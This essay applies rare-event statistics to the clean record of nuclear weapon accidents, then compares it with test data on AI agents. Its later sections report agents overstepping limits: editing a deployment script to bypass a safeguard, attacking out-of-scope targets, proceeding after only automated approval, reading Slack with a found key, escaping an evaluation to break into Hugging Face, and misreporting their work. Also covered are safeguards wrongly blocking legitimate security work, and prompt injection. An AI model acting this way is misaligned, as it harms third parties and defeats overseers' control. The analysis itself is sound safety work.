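The American list is the most detailed. The Defense Department claimed that it was complete to the best of its knowledge, but researchers have since found omissions. Disclosure in the United States and Britain has depended heavily on outsiders using their legal right to request information. Russian and French researchers have had to wait for participants to talk, so accidents that ended well and had a hero are more likely to become known. These gaps limit what anyone can infer from the lack of an accidental nuclear detonation.

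Much less is public about China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. None has published a list of its nuclear weapon accidents, and Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons. The clearest official admission concerns a missile without a nuclear warhead. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan, which left it little choice but to admit the accident. India later dismissed three air force officers.

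## What zero accidental detonations proves

No country is known to have had an accidental nuclear detonation. A review found that Sandia could not calculate how unsafe a given weapon would be in an accident, which might have been grounds for replacing the whole American stockpile. But according to the National Security Archive's summary of Brodie's history, senior officials in the 1970s reasoned that because no accident had yet caused a nuclear detonation, they could do more studies and improve the stockpile gradually. Sandia's experts found this disturbing, and the statistics of rare events mostly support their concern.

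### An upper limit from a clean record

Suppose every accident has the same probability *p* of causing a nuclear detonation, and that accidents are independent of each other. One accident then passes without a detonation with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* accidents in a row do so with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a long clean record would be a remarkable coincidence. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of *p* that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives the largest value that remains:

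*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three and use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such trials, recommends it for samples of more than 30.

| Clean record | Upper limit on *p* (95% confidence) | Rule of three |
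|---|---|---|
| 23 weapons exposed to fire | 12.2% | 13.0% |
| 32 accidents on the Defense Department's list | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| 1,000 accidents and incidents | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 3 million accidents | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

The figures of 23 and 1,000 come from Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control*. They describe what Bill Stevens found in the files after he took over Sandia's safety department in 1968, and he thought they were far too small to calculate the odds from. The United States had 32 listed accidents in 31 years. At that pace, it would take about three million years of experience to confirm the one-in-a-million limit for accidents.

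The risk could have been far below the 9% limit, since perfectly safe weapons would have left the same record. But unsafe weapons could easily have left it too. If each of the 32 accidents had carried a one-in-fifty chance of a nuclear detonation, the chance of getting through all of them without one would have been 52%. At one in a million, the standard, it would have been 99.997%. Weapons that met the standard would therefore have been less than twice as likely to produce a clean record as weapons 20,000 times worse.

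### How the starting belief drives the answer

Bayesian statistics can give the probability that the next accident will cause a detonation, which a confidence limit does not. It requires a prior, a belief about *p* held before looking at the record. A prior can conveniently be written as imaginary experience, such as one detonation in 100 accidents. If the prior is worth one detonation in *m* accidents, then after *n* real accidents without a detonation the estimate becomes 1/(*m* + *n*).

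| Prior | Estimate before the record | After 32 clean accidents | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 2 (every value of *p* equally likely) | 50% | 2.9% | 0.10% |
| One in 100 | 1% | 0.76% | 0.09% |
| One in a million | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |

Thirty-two accidents without a nuclear detonation are too few to show that the chance of detonation in an accident is as low as one in a million. Someone who began with no idea of the risk would lower their estimate considerably, but not to anywhere near that figure. The record would barely change the estimate of someone who already believed the one-in-a-million figure.

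Engineers who build software for aircraft have the same difficulty. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined the requirement that critical aircraft systems suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They showed that an observer with no useful prior knowledge, after watching a system run for any period without failure, should give only even odds that it will run as long again. They also showed that anyone who concludes, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a program has an even chance of lasting a million hours must have thought the chance nearly even before the test began.

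Their formula for an ignorant observer, applied to the 81 years since the first nuclear weapon, gives a one-in-five chance of an accidental detonation in the next 20 years. This is surely too high, because it ignores everything engineers know about the weapons and treats a bomb in a bunker like a bomb on airborne alert. Correcting it requires deciding which past events resemble future ones.

### What counts as a trial

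At most 16 of the 32 accidents, described in the opening section, involved a complete weapon whose own design had to prevent a nuclear explosion, so 32 is too many trials for judging the weapons' safety devices. With 16 trials, the upper limit rises from 9% to 17%.

Weapons in the same crash are also not fully separate trials, since they go through much the same fall, impact and fire. The six B-52 crashes involved 16 bombs. Counting bombs gives a limit of 17% again, while counting crashes gives 39%. The right limit is somewhere between, because bombs in the same crash can still behave quite differently, as the two at Goldsboro did after leaving the aircraft at different heights.

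Pooling accidents also assumes that the weapons were alike. The Mark 39, the type of bomb that fell at Goldsboro, had four such trials, two there and two at Yuba City. Four trials without a detonation are consistent with a failure rate of up to 53%. Modern weapons have had no such trials. Strong and weak links entered the stockpile in 1977, and the only later accident on the list, Damascus, involved a warhead without them. The 32 accidents therefore provide no evidence about how well strong links work in a real crash.

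A total of 1,000 incidents looks like stronger evidence, but its strength depends on which incidents are counted. The Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (1967) opens with the inert Mark 6 that ran its firing sequence during unloading. It also includes a truck that hit a bomb's trolley on an unlit road at night, leaving the bomb undamaged, and a forklift that pushed 16 boxes of explosive castings off a trailer. Neither the truck nor the forklift accident came close to testing an arming circuit.

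The same list includes events that a count of detonations leaves out. In at least six entries, the detonators of an inert weapon fired, from causes that included a wiring error, a technician's slip and a faulty timer. The weapons did not explode because they contained no live explosive. Crews would not normally have handled a live weapon in that state, so these were not failures of the safety system in service, but it would be odd to ignore them while counting the forklift incident.

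Secrecy affects the count of accidents much more than the count of detonations. A nuclear explosion of any size would be very hard to hide, so the count of zero is reliable. A government can easily hide an accident without a detonation, and each one that comes to light makes the weapons look safer. According to Maggelet and Oskins, the American list had 17 accidents in 1968, 27 by 1977 and 32 in 1980. The upper limit on the chance of a detonation per accident fell from 16% to 9%, almost entirely because officials added old accidents to the list. With Maggelet and Oskins's own total of about 66, it would be 4%.

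Hidden near misses matter more, and a lack of reports is weak evidence that there were none. The paper *Missing data as data* uses the example of burglaries in a city. If 99% of residents report on their experience and none mentions a burglary, burglaries are at least rare. If only 10% report, the lack of burglary reports is much weaker evidence. For accidents with Soviet or French weapons, outsiders' information is closer to the 10% case.

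### Estimating from a near miss

A near miss provides more information than a count of detonations because it shows how far the sequence toward detonation got. The chance that an accident causes a detonation is the chance that the first barrier fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails once the first has, and so on to the last. In Weapon 1 at Goldsboro, every barrier except the arm/safe switch had failed or completed its step in the sequence. The chance of a nuclear detonation from that point was therefore the chance, *s*, that the switch would turn in a mid-air break-up.

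The risk for bombs in general is *s* times the chance that a crash takes a bomb that far. One of the 16 bombs in the B-52 crashes got that far, which suggests a risk of *s*/16 per bomb.

| Assumed chance *s* that the switch turns | Risk per bomb in a crash | Multiple of the one-in-a-million limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 160 | 6,250 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,600 | 625 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 16,000 | about 60 |
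| 1 in 62,500 | 1 in a million | 1 |

The result depends entirely on *s*, which the accidents hardly limit. Two switches went through the Goldsboro break-up without arming electrically, and two trials without a failure are consistent with any value of *s* up to 78%. Charlie Burks's thirty-odd incidents don't give a rate either, but they make very low values implausible. For *s* to be as low as 1 in 62,500, the thirty incidents would have to come from nearly two million exposures, each as hard on the switch as a break-up.

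The other factor, the chance of reaching the last barrier, is also uncertain. One event in 16 gives a 95% interval from about 1 in 600 to 3 in 10, even before allowing for bombs that fell together. The table shows which assumptions matter, but none of its rows is a reliable estimate.

Near misses are better at exposing bad models than the absence of accidental detonations. Suppose an analyst in 1960 had given each of a bomb's first three barriers a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing in a crash and treated the failures as independent. The estimated chance of all three failing would have been one in a million. All three failed on one of the first six bombs to go through a B-52 crash. The most likely explanation is that the barriers were not independent, as the Goldsboro break-up showed.

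### What engineering has to carry

Experience cannot show that the risk is anywhere near as low as one in a million, so the rest of the case has to come from knowledge of how the parts behave. According to Donnell, Sandia's position is that destructive tests in every specified accident environment would cost too much, that the facilities for some of them do not exist, and that no number of tests would be enough because possible accidents vary too widely. Designers instead rely on properties such as melting points, which stay the same even in fires nobody has foreseen.

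Physical parts have an advantage over software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers can build a part to withstand more stress than it will meet, then trust it under ordinary stress, because its behaviour changes smoothly as the stress rises. A program has no equivalent of heat or load, and can fail on one unremarkable input after handling millions of others. If a weak link melts well before a strong link softens, engineers can measure that margin with a few tests.

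But the margin covers only the failures that somebody thought of. It doesn't help if current bypasses the strong links or a single cause defeats both. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote their own versions of the same program, in the hope that the versions would fail on different inputs. Reliability improved, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. One reason is that inputs hard for one team tend to be hard for the others. Designers of two different strong links could likewise overlook the same kind of accident.

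Drell and colleagues concluded in 1990 that it was "physically impossible to confirm quantitatively for all contingencies" that weapons met limits such as one in a million. They wanted to keep the limits but also to have the laboratories find the largest remaining sources of danger and look for technology to remove them, which is possible without knowing the exact risk. In the early 1990s, Britain's guidelines for nuclear power stations forbade anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked. Assuming that a single strong link fails as often as once in 1,000 times is similarly cautious.

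Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the problem two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Faster computers had made far longer tests possible, but doubts about whether the test equipment was right now limited what those tests could show. They put more weight than before on separating a claim from the confidence people should have in it. For example, an engineer might reasonably be 90% or 99% sure of a claim of "one in a million". Littlewood and Strigini also warned that following good practice does not guarantee a very reliable system.

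### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this doubt into a formula. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe X on the condition that its argument, A, is sound. The probability that matters also has to include the case where it is not:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion, which is also the limit for accidental detonation over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it does. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

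A weapon that meets the one-in-a-million limit on paper may still exceed it. If the argument that it meets the limit has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the weapon would then have a one-in-1,000 chance of detonating in an accident, the overall risk is about 11 in a million.

A 1% chance of a flaw may be too low an estimate for the weapons laboratories. In 1959 Los Alamos found that it could not vouch for the one-point safety of four systems already in service, and in 1988 the one-point safety of the W79 shell came into doubt. These were out of a few dozen designs in all. Ord and colleagues also cite the 1954 Castle Bravo test. Los Alamos designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. The designers were highly competent, worked in a hard science and knew the stakes. For comparison, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate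 that between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones.

One objection is that an unknown flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. This holds for a stated risk of 30%, but when the stated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be at most one in a billion lower. Another objection is that the reasoning applies to everything, since any argument might be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. They praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, for offering three arguments, each of which still holds if the one before it fails.

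Nuclear weapons also have more than one protection against accidental detonation. If the strong links fail in a crash, the crew has still not sent an arming signal, and if the explosive detonates at one point, the core should still not produce a nuclear yield. Kidder's proposal to stop flying the weapons in peacetime is the most independent protection, because it works even if every calculation about the warhead is wrong.

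### Whether anyone would be left to notice

A clean record can mislead if a bad outcome would have left no one to record it. Ord and colleagues describe this problem in the safety case for particle accelerators. Physicists had argued that the Earth's survival through billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions showed that such collisions were harmless. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that any observers must live on a planet that survived, however rare such planets are. By then, the accelerator had been running for five years on the flawed argument. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected version still put the risk at less than one in a trillion a year.

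An accidental detonation in North Carolina would have killed a great many people, but many others would have survived to record it. The absence of a detonation is therefore ordinary evidence about accidents of that kind and needs no correction. The evidence is different for accidents that might have started a nuclear war, as Iklé feared at Thule and Carlson had feared in 1959, because far fewer people might have survived to record them.

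If weapons had a one-in-fifty chance of detonating in each of 32 accidents, the chance of a clean record, with no detonations, would be about 52%. If one in ten such detonations had led to a war that left nobody to study the subject, a surviving researcher would have roughly a 55% chance of finding a clean record. If half had, the chance would be about 69%. The clean record would give a survivor no evidence about the risk of detonation only if every detonation had led to such a war.

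Even one in ten is probably too high, because commanders would have had to mistake one explosion for an attack and retaliate on a large scale, and the resulting war would have had to leave no historians anywhere. Many of the 32 accidents also happened inside the United States when tensions were not especially high. The correction is therefore small. It matters more for false alarms and for Thule, where the explosion would also have destroyed the means of explaining it. This problem hardly affects near misses, because the people involved lived to report them.

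### Luck or good engineering

The clean record has produced two readings, and each has a strong case behind it.

| | Good engineering | Luck |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | The explosives of six bombs detonated at Palomares and Thule, after the Air Force had converted the B28 to a one-point-safe design, and none gave a nuclear yield | At Goldsboro only a low-voltage switch kept a bomb from detonating, and switches of this kind had turned by accident some thirty times |
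| Supporting evidence | The arm/safe switch stayed on "safe" through a break-up, as designed | At Grand Forks in 1980 the wind, and no safety device, kept a fire away from the weapons |
| Weakest point | Six clean detonations allow a failure rate of up to 39% | Nobody knows how likely the switch was to turn |

Kidder took a strong form of the first view in 1990, when he called the nuclear safety record of American weapons "perfect". He also wrote, wrongly, that their explosive had detonated in only two accidents. The Defense Atomic Support Agency had recorded others, including a B-47 crash in which a bomb's explosive left a crater 35 feet across. The mistake weakens his own case, since every such detonation of a complete weapon without a nuclear yield is more evidence for the design of the core. In the same reply he wrote that more than half the weapons in the stockpile lacked some important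 modern safety features, though he did not think this made them unsafe.

Mello went further in 1995 and estimated that an American's risk of dying in a nuclear weapon accident was roughly a million times smaller than the risk from other kinds of accident. That estimate depends heavily on the probability assigned to a nuclear detonation, which cannot be determined from the clean record. At the other extreme, a 2011 post on Arms Control Wonk suggested, only partly as a joke, that people who doubt the existence of guardian angels should look at the accident record.

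The engineering interpretation is more convincing for the cores. Six events are weak statistical evidence, but a physical explanation and the hydronuclear experiments support the same conclusion.

Luck better explains the record of the old arming circuits, since Stan Spray's tests showed that the assumptions behind them were wrong. Those circuits never accidentally set off a nuclear detonation partly because few accidents tested them severely.

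The United States could have avoided an accidental nuclear detonation without extraordinary luck. If each of the 16 accidents with a complete weapon had carried a one-in-twenty chance of a nuclear detonation, the chance of having none would still have been 44%. That risk per accident would have been 50,000 times the limit that Walske set.

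## Measuring the two failures in AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as code, files and networks. People who deploy agents face a version of the always/never dilemma. They want an agent to always finish the tasks they authorise and never take an out-of-scope action, meaning one that goes beyond what they authorised. There has never been an accidental nuclear detonation, but agents fail in both ways often enough for researchers to count the failures.

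### Two failures that can happen together

An agent can fail to complete an authorised task because it lacks the skill, gives up early, refuses or is blocked by a filter. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, looks for the other failure in its security tests. AISI calls an action "cheating" if the agent uses out-of-scope or prohibited means to reach the task's goal.

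As that definition implies, an agent can complete its task by going out of scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the company's flagship model that September, gives an example. A user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed branch of the code. A safeguard allowed deployments only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception and tried again. If this had worked, a count of finished tasks would have included it as a success. AISI warns that cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, and reports that every model it checked attempted to cheat.

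OpenAI measured both failures in one test. It took very hard problems from a hacking benchmark and planted an easier, unauthorised target beside each one. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, but it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs. Its failures were the right outcome if the only alternative was to cheat.

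### What tighter controls cost

Operators limit out-of-scope actions with permissions, which restrict what an agent can reach or require it to ask first, and with filters, which block requests or actions that look dangerous. Both rely on incomplete information. A defender testing a company's own network runs mostly the same commands as an intruder, so a stricter filter blocks more defenders as well as more intruders. Each extra check also adds a step that must go right before the agent can finish, like another switch in series.

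OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplace software for email, messaging and sales, with ambiguous instructions that made mistakes likely. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when to stop and get the user's approval. It counted outcomes such as unauthorised payments or data leaks as misaligned.

If the policy makes the agent pause in 300 of every 1,000 tasks, and the user fails to answer in time one time in five, 60 tasks stall. The number of stalled tasks is an assumption, and the other figures follow from OpenAI's results.

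| Per 1,000 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned outcomes without the policy | 188 | 34 |
| Misaligned outcomes with the policy | 80 | 30 |
| Misaligned outcomes prevented | 108 | 4 |
| Tasks stalled (assumed) | 60 | 60 |
| Tasks stalled per outcome prevented | 0.6 | 15 |

The policy is clearly worth having for Sol. For Astra, it is worth having only if a misaligned outcome is worse than 15 stalled tasks, which may be true of a wrong payment but not of an unnecessary email. Astra's gain is also small and could be partly chance, since its data leaks rose slightly with the policy, from 4.3% to 4.5%.

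There are far fewer measurements of legitimate work that safeguards wrongly stop. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and is less likely to refuse harmless ones. This shows that a better model can improve on both failures at once, but not what happens when a company tightens the controls on an existing model, as OpenAI did when it trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as high risk.

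AISI found very few cases of Astra refusing to help with AI safety research, so wrongful refusals are not a problem in every field. They are harder to avoid in security work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), Hugging Face ran into guardrails when it used leading American models to analyse the attack, so it turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model. This case shows a safeguard obstructing the victim of an attack, but a rate can't be estimated from one case.

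### "Always": how long a task an agent can finish

The best-known measure of what agents can complete comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models tasks that human experts have also done, uses the experts' time as the length of each task, and fits a curve of success against length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is 80%.

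An agent's time horizons at 50% and 80% success can be far apart. METR originally put those of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) relayed in *tdko's Shortform*. A user who wanted the higher success rate had to set tasks less than a fifth as long.

Nuclear weapon designers aimed for a reliability of 0.995. If METR's type of curve, which is logistic in the logarithm of task length, held at that level, GPT-5 would have reached 99.5% only on tasks that take a person about 12 seconds. This extrapolates well beyond what METR tested, and GPT-5 is now an old model, but it shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to dependable performance.

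Newer models have much longer horizons, and METR's staff are much less sure of the values. They estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, who works at METR, gives the reasons:

- the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones;
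- for many of the long tasks, METR had to estimate how long a person would take;
- the best models already solve nearly everything in the suite.

The last problem is the most serious, because METR can't set an upper limit on a model's ability without tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026) concludes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might have been a statistical artefact.

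METR updated its chart in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

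The models did worse on tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Weak judgement matters for the "never" side too, because an agent often has to judge what its instructions cover.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the original tasks were too artificial to support claims about real work. He draws partly on METR's own list of limitations, which includes automatic scoring and how few tasks are "punishing". His conclusion that we can learn almost nothing from the chart is too strong. Models that could not finish a one-hour task in 2024 now finish much longer ones, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in December 2026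 GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over AISI's simulated company network in every completed run. But he is right about the missing penalties, because a test that doesn't penalize reckless steps can't show whether an agent would avoid them.

### "Never": how often agents leave their scope

In September 2026 AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. The simulation reached no live systems, and the testers switched off the classifiers meant to block this kind of activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

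This reverses the ranking in OpenAI's own tests, where Astra stayed within its limits far more often than Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tried to get round a denied action | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI: kept going after a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI: attacked a planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| AISI: completed an out-of-scope attack in simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

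Skill may explain part of the difference, because AISI's figure counts only completed attacks. But AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general at a higher rate. More likely, the result depends heavily on the situation. OpenAI's tests put a clear barrier or an obvious side target in front of the model, while AISI's simulations left internet access apparently open by accident after earlier attempts had failed.

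In an earlier set of AISI runs, which OpenAI published with the model, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it more explicitly. The clearer instructions cut the rate about thirtyfold without blocking any authorised work.

Asking for permission helped less than it should have, because an approval step only protects people if someone is there to answer. Astra tried to ask in 81% of the runs AISI examined, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some cases, Astra had identified the reply as automated in its reasoning.

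AISI's main reservation is that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the 29.2% overstates the danger. AISI can't rule this out, but agents also went out of scope on the real internet during its own testing. In 10 of 122 runs of one security challenge, which AISI ran with several models, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Of the 19 actions AISI catalogued, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol with its classifiers off.

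### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the new model was less prone than its predecessor to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished, but more likely to continue without asking permission and to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. OpenAI had reduced one failure and increased the other, this time through training rather than a change in permissions.

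*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". Jain also said that the model fell short in how it told users what it had done. That makes the problem of agents leaving their scope worse, since a user who gets an inaccurate report may never learn that it happened.

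The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. It had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to OpenAI's report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. So the replacement seems to have returned to GPT-6 Astra's standard on scope, but part of the reporting problem remained.

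### Against one in a million

Walske's limit for a nuclear detonation in an accident was one in a million per weapon. The table compares this limit with the rates for agents.

| Measurement | Rate | Multiple of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, AISI simulation, classifiers off | 29.2% | 292,000 |
| Several models, AISI's live incident | 8.2% | 82,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI simulation, classifiers off | 6.3% | 63,000 |
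| Astra, AISI simulation, explicit scope | 0.4% | 4,000 |
| Astra, OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding tasks | 0.063% | about 630 |

The comparison is loose, partly because researchers choose test runs to provoke failure. AISI based its simulation on cases where models had attacked real software projects, and it removed a safeguard that normal users would have had, which is a little like testing a bomb without its strong links. Walske's limit also assumes that something has already gone wrong, so harshness alone doesn't make the test unfair. But nobody knows how often ordinary work puts an agent in a situation like AISI's, whereas the Air Force knew roughly how often its bombers crashed.

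The last row is closer to everyday use. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra, and an automated monitor flagged 34 responses as serious, compared with 73 for Sol. A serious response is one that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

AI agents and nuclear weapons differ even more in harm per event than in the rates. In one of the 34 cases, Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. If each case cost $10,000 to fix, an invented figure, the average cost would be about $6 a task, which many companies would accept. An accidental nuclear detonation could kill hundreds of thousands of people. The $6 average is less reassuring if a few out-of-scope actions are far worse than the rest, as the break-in at Hugging Face was.

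Agents also provide far more data than nuclear weapon accidents did. The United States listed 32 such accidents in 31 years, while a million coding tasks at Astra's rate would produce about 630 serious flags. This makes common failures fairly easy to measure, but not rare, severe ones. OpenAI's monitor has a higher category for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan, and it flagged no such case in the 54,218 tasks. By the rule of three, that supports an upper limit of about one in 18,000, which is 55 times Walske's limit. This limit holds only if the monitor would have recognised such a plan.

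## Which nuclear safety methods carry over to AI agents

The nuclear record can seem to show that fallible people can manage AI agents, since they managed something as dangerous as nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of these weapons during a long and hostile rivalry. Some weapons crashed or burned, others were lost at sea, and officials often put off repairs they knew were needed. Yet there is no known accidental nuclear detonation. Governments also accepted safeguards that made the weapons less ready for use, such as coded locks, two-person rules and an end to airborne alert.

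Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that the United States and China can avoid the worst outcomes from AI by talking to each other, as the Cold War powers did, but they think the differences between the two technologies matter more than the similarities. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, credit arms control with reducing past dangers and want AI researchers to learn from it, though they consider current arms control unprepared for advanced AI. Jonathan Zhang, who heads the Singapore AI Association, is more hopeful in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*. He thinks AI can achieve in far less time what took aviation most of the 20th century, because people already know the goal is safety that outsiders can verify.

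The clean record can't support much of this, since weapons far more dangerous than the official limits allowed could easily have had the same record. AI agents don't have a clean record. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general counts 80 incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, as showing a "loss of control". The loss of control is an allegation, but the break-in is not in dispute.

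A better argument rests on the work of Sandia's engineers, who discovered that the weapons were less safe than officials believed and designed protections that lowered the risk, regardless of how lucky the early years had been. This argument depends on whether the same protections would work on an AI agent.

### Withholding tools and credentials

The simplest nuclear safeguard was to keep the capsule out of the bomb. The counterpart is to give an agent no tool or credential (a password or digital key) that it doesn't need. An agent without access to the payment system can't make a wrong payment, even if its reasoning fails. Operators can also copy in-flight insertion by issuing a key when a task reaches the step that needs it and cancelling it afterwards.

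In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment, meaning that a model behaves as its developers intend. It therefore thinks developers should train their most advanced models without live internet access. The great strength of this safeguard is that it doesn't require a theory of what goes on inside the model.

However, a bomb could not fetch its own capsule, whereas an agent can find a key that nobody gave it, as Astra did when it used one to read Slack messages. A technician could also look inside a bomb and see that the capsule was missing, but an agent's isolation from the internet depends on many settings, and a wrong one may go unnoticed until an agent uses it. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), one of OpenAI's agents reached a public chatbot during a training task.

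The armed services abandoned separation for nuclear weapons because they wanted weapons that were ready at once. Companies buy agents to work unattended across email, code and databases, so withholding any access makes the agents less useful to them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' account of a roundtable of more than 60 specialists that February, calls the nuclear analogy "informative and incomplete". It warns of "function creep", in which a tool that an agency adopted for a support job gradually takes on riskier decisions. It proposes firebreaks, which would require a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation for each such step. The proposal is meant for AI in nuclear systems, but it would also suit an office agent whose permissions keep growing.

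### An approval that ordinary input cannot imitate

AI agents can mistake stray input for a command, much as ordinary aircraft power could turn the old ready/safe switch. An agent's instructions are text, like the emails and web pages it works on, so it may treat a sentence on a web page as an order. Attackers exploit this by planting such sentences, which security researchers call prompt injection.

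A counterpart to the strong link would replace written approval with a one-time digital token. When a person approved one particular action, such as a payment of a stated amount, a separate system would issue the token, and the bank or server would refuse to act without it. This would have helped in AISI's tests, where Astra itself decided what counted as permission and sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply, because such a reply would not have produced a token.

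Unlike a fire, an agent can look for a token that someone left in a file, find another route to the same result or persuade a person to approve the action. Barriers around agents therefore have to meet the same standard as a coded lock, which must withstand a thief, even if the agent is persistent rather than malicious.

Jason Matheny, a former US deputy national security adviser, has asked for "the permissive action link for AI", by which he meant a device that each rival would be glad to see the other use. Klyman and Piliero, who quote him, write that the United States shared its nuclear weapon lock technology with the Soviet Union.

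An agent can also get past a strong barrier by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, an agent that makes 10,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through. Operators could copy the strong link's lockout and suspend an agent after its third blocked attempt, which would cut the chance to about 3 in 10,000. But agents often run into access errors for innocent reasons, so this would stop a lot of authorised work. Operators might then turn the lockout off, much as the Strategic Air Command left the Minuteman missile's lock open.

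### Isolation, and barriers that fail together

A sandbox, which is a closed computing environment, is the AI agent's counterpart to the warhead's metal barriers. OpenAI also uses virtual machines, which separate the agent's work from the underlying computer, and a perimeter that cuts the whole cluster of machines off from the internet.

A sandbox needs openings, as the warhead's barrier did, because an agent with no files or software to work on is useless. But an agent could escape through any of these openings. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to attack every service a model could access during training, including the internet cache, which stores copies of online material.

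Unlike a metal barrier in a nuclear weapon, a sandbox can become less effective as what it contains becomes more powerful, because a more capable agent can find a flaw that its predecessor missed. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It also uses monitoring, but according to InfoCom it has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. An increase in capability can therefore weaken both layers at once, much as the break-up of the bomber at Goldsboro got past three barriers.

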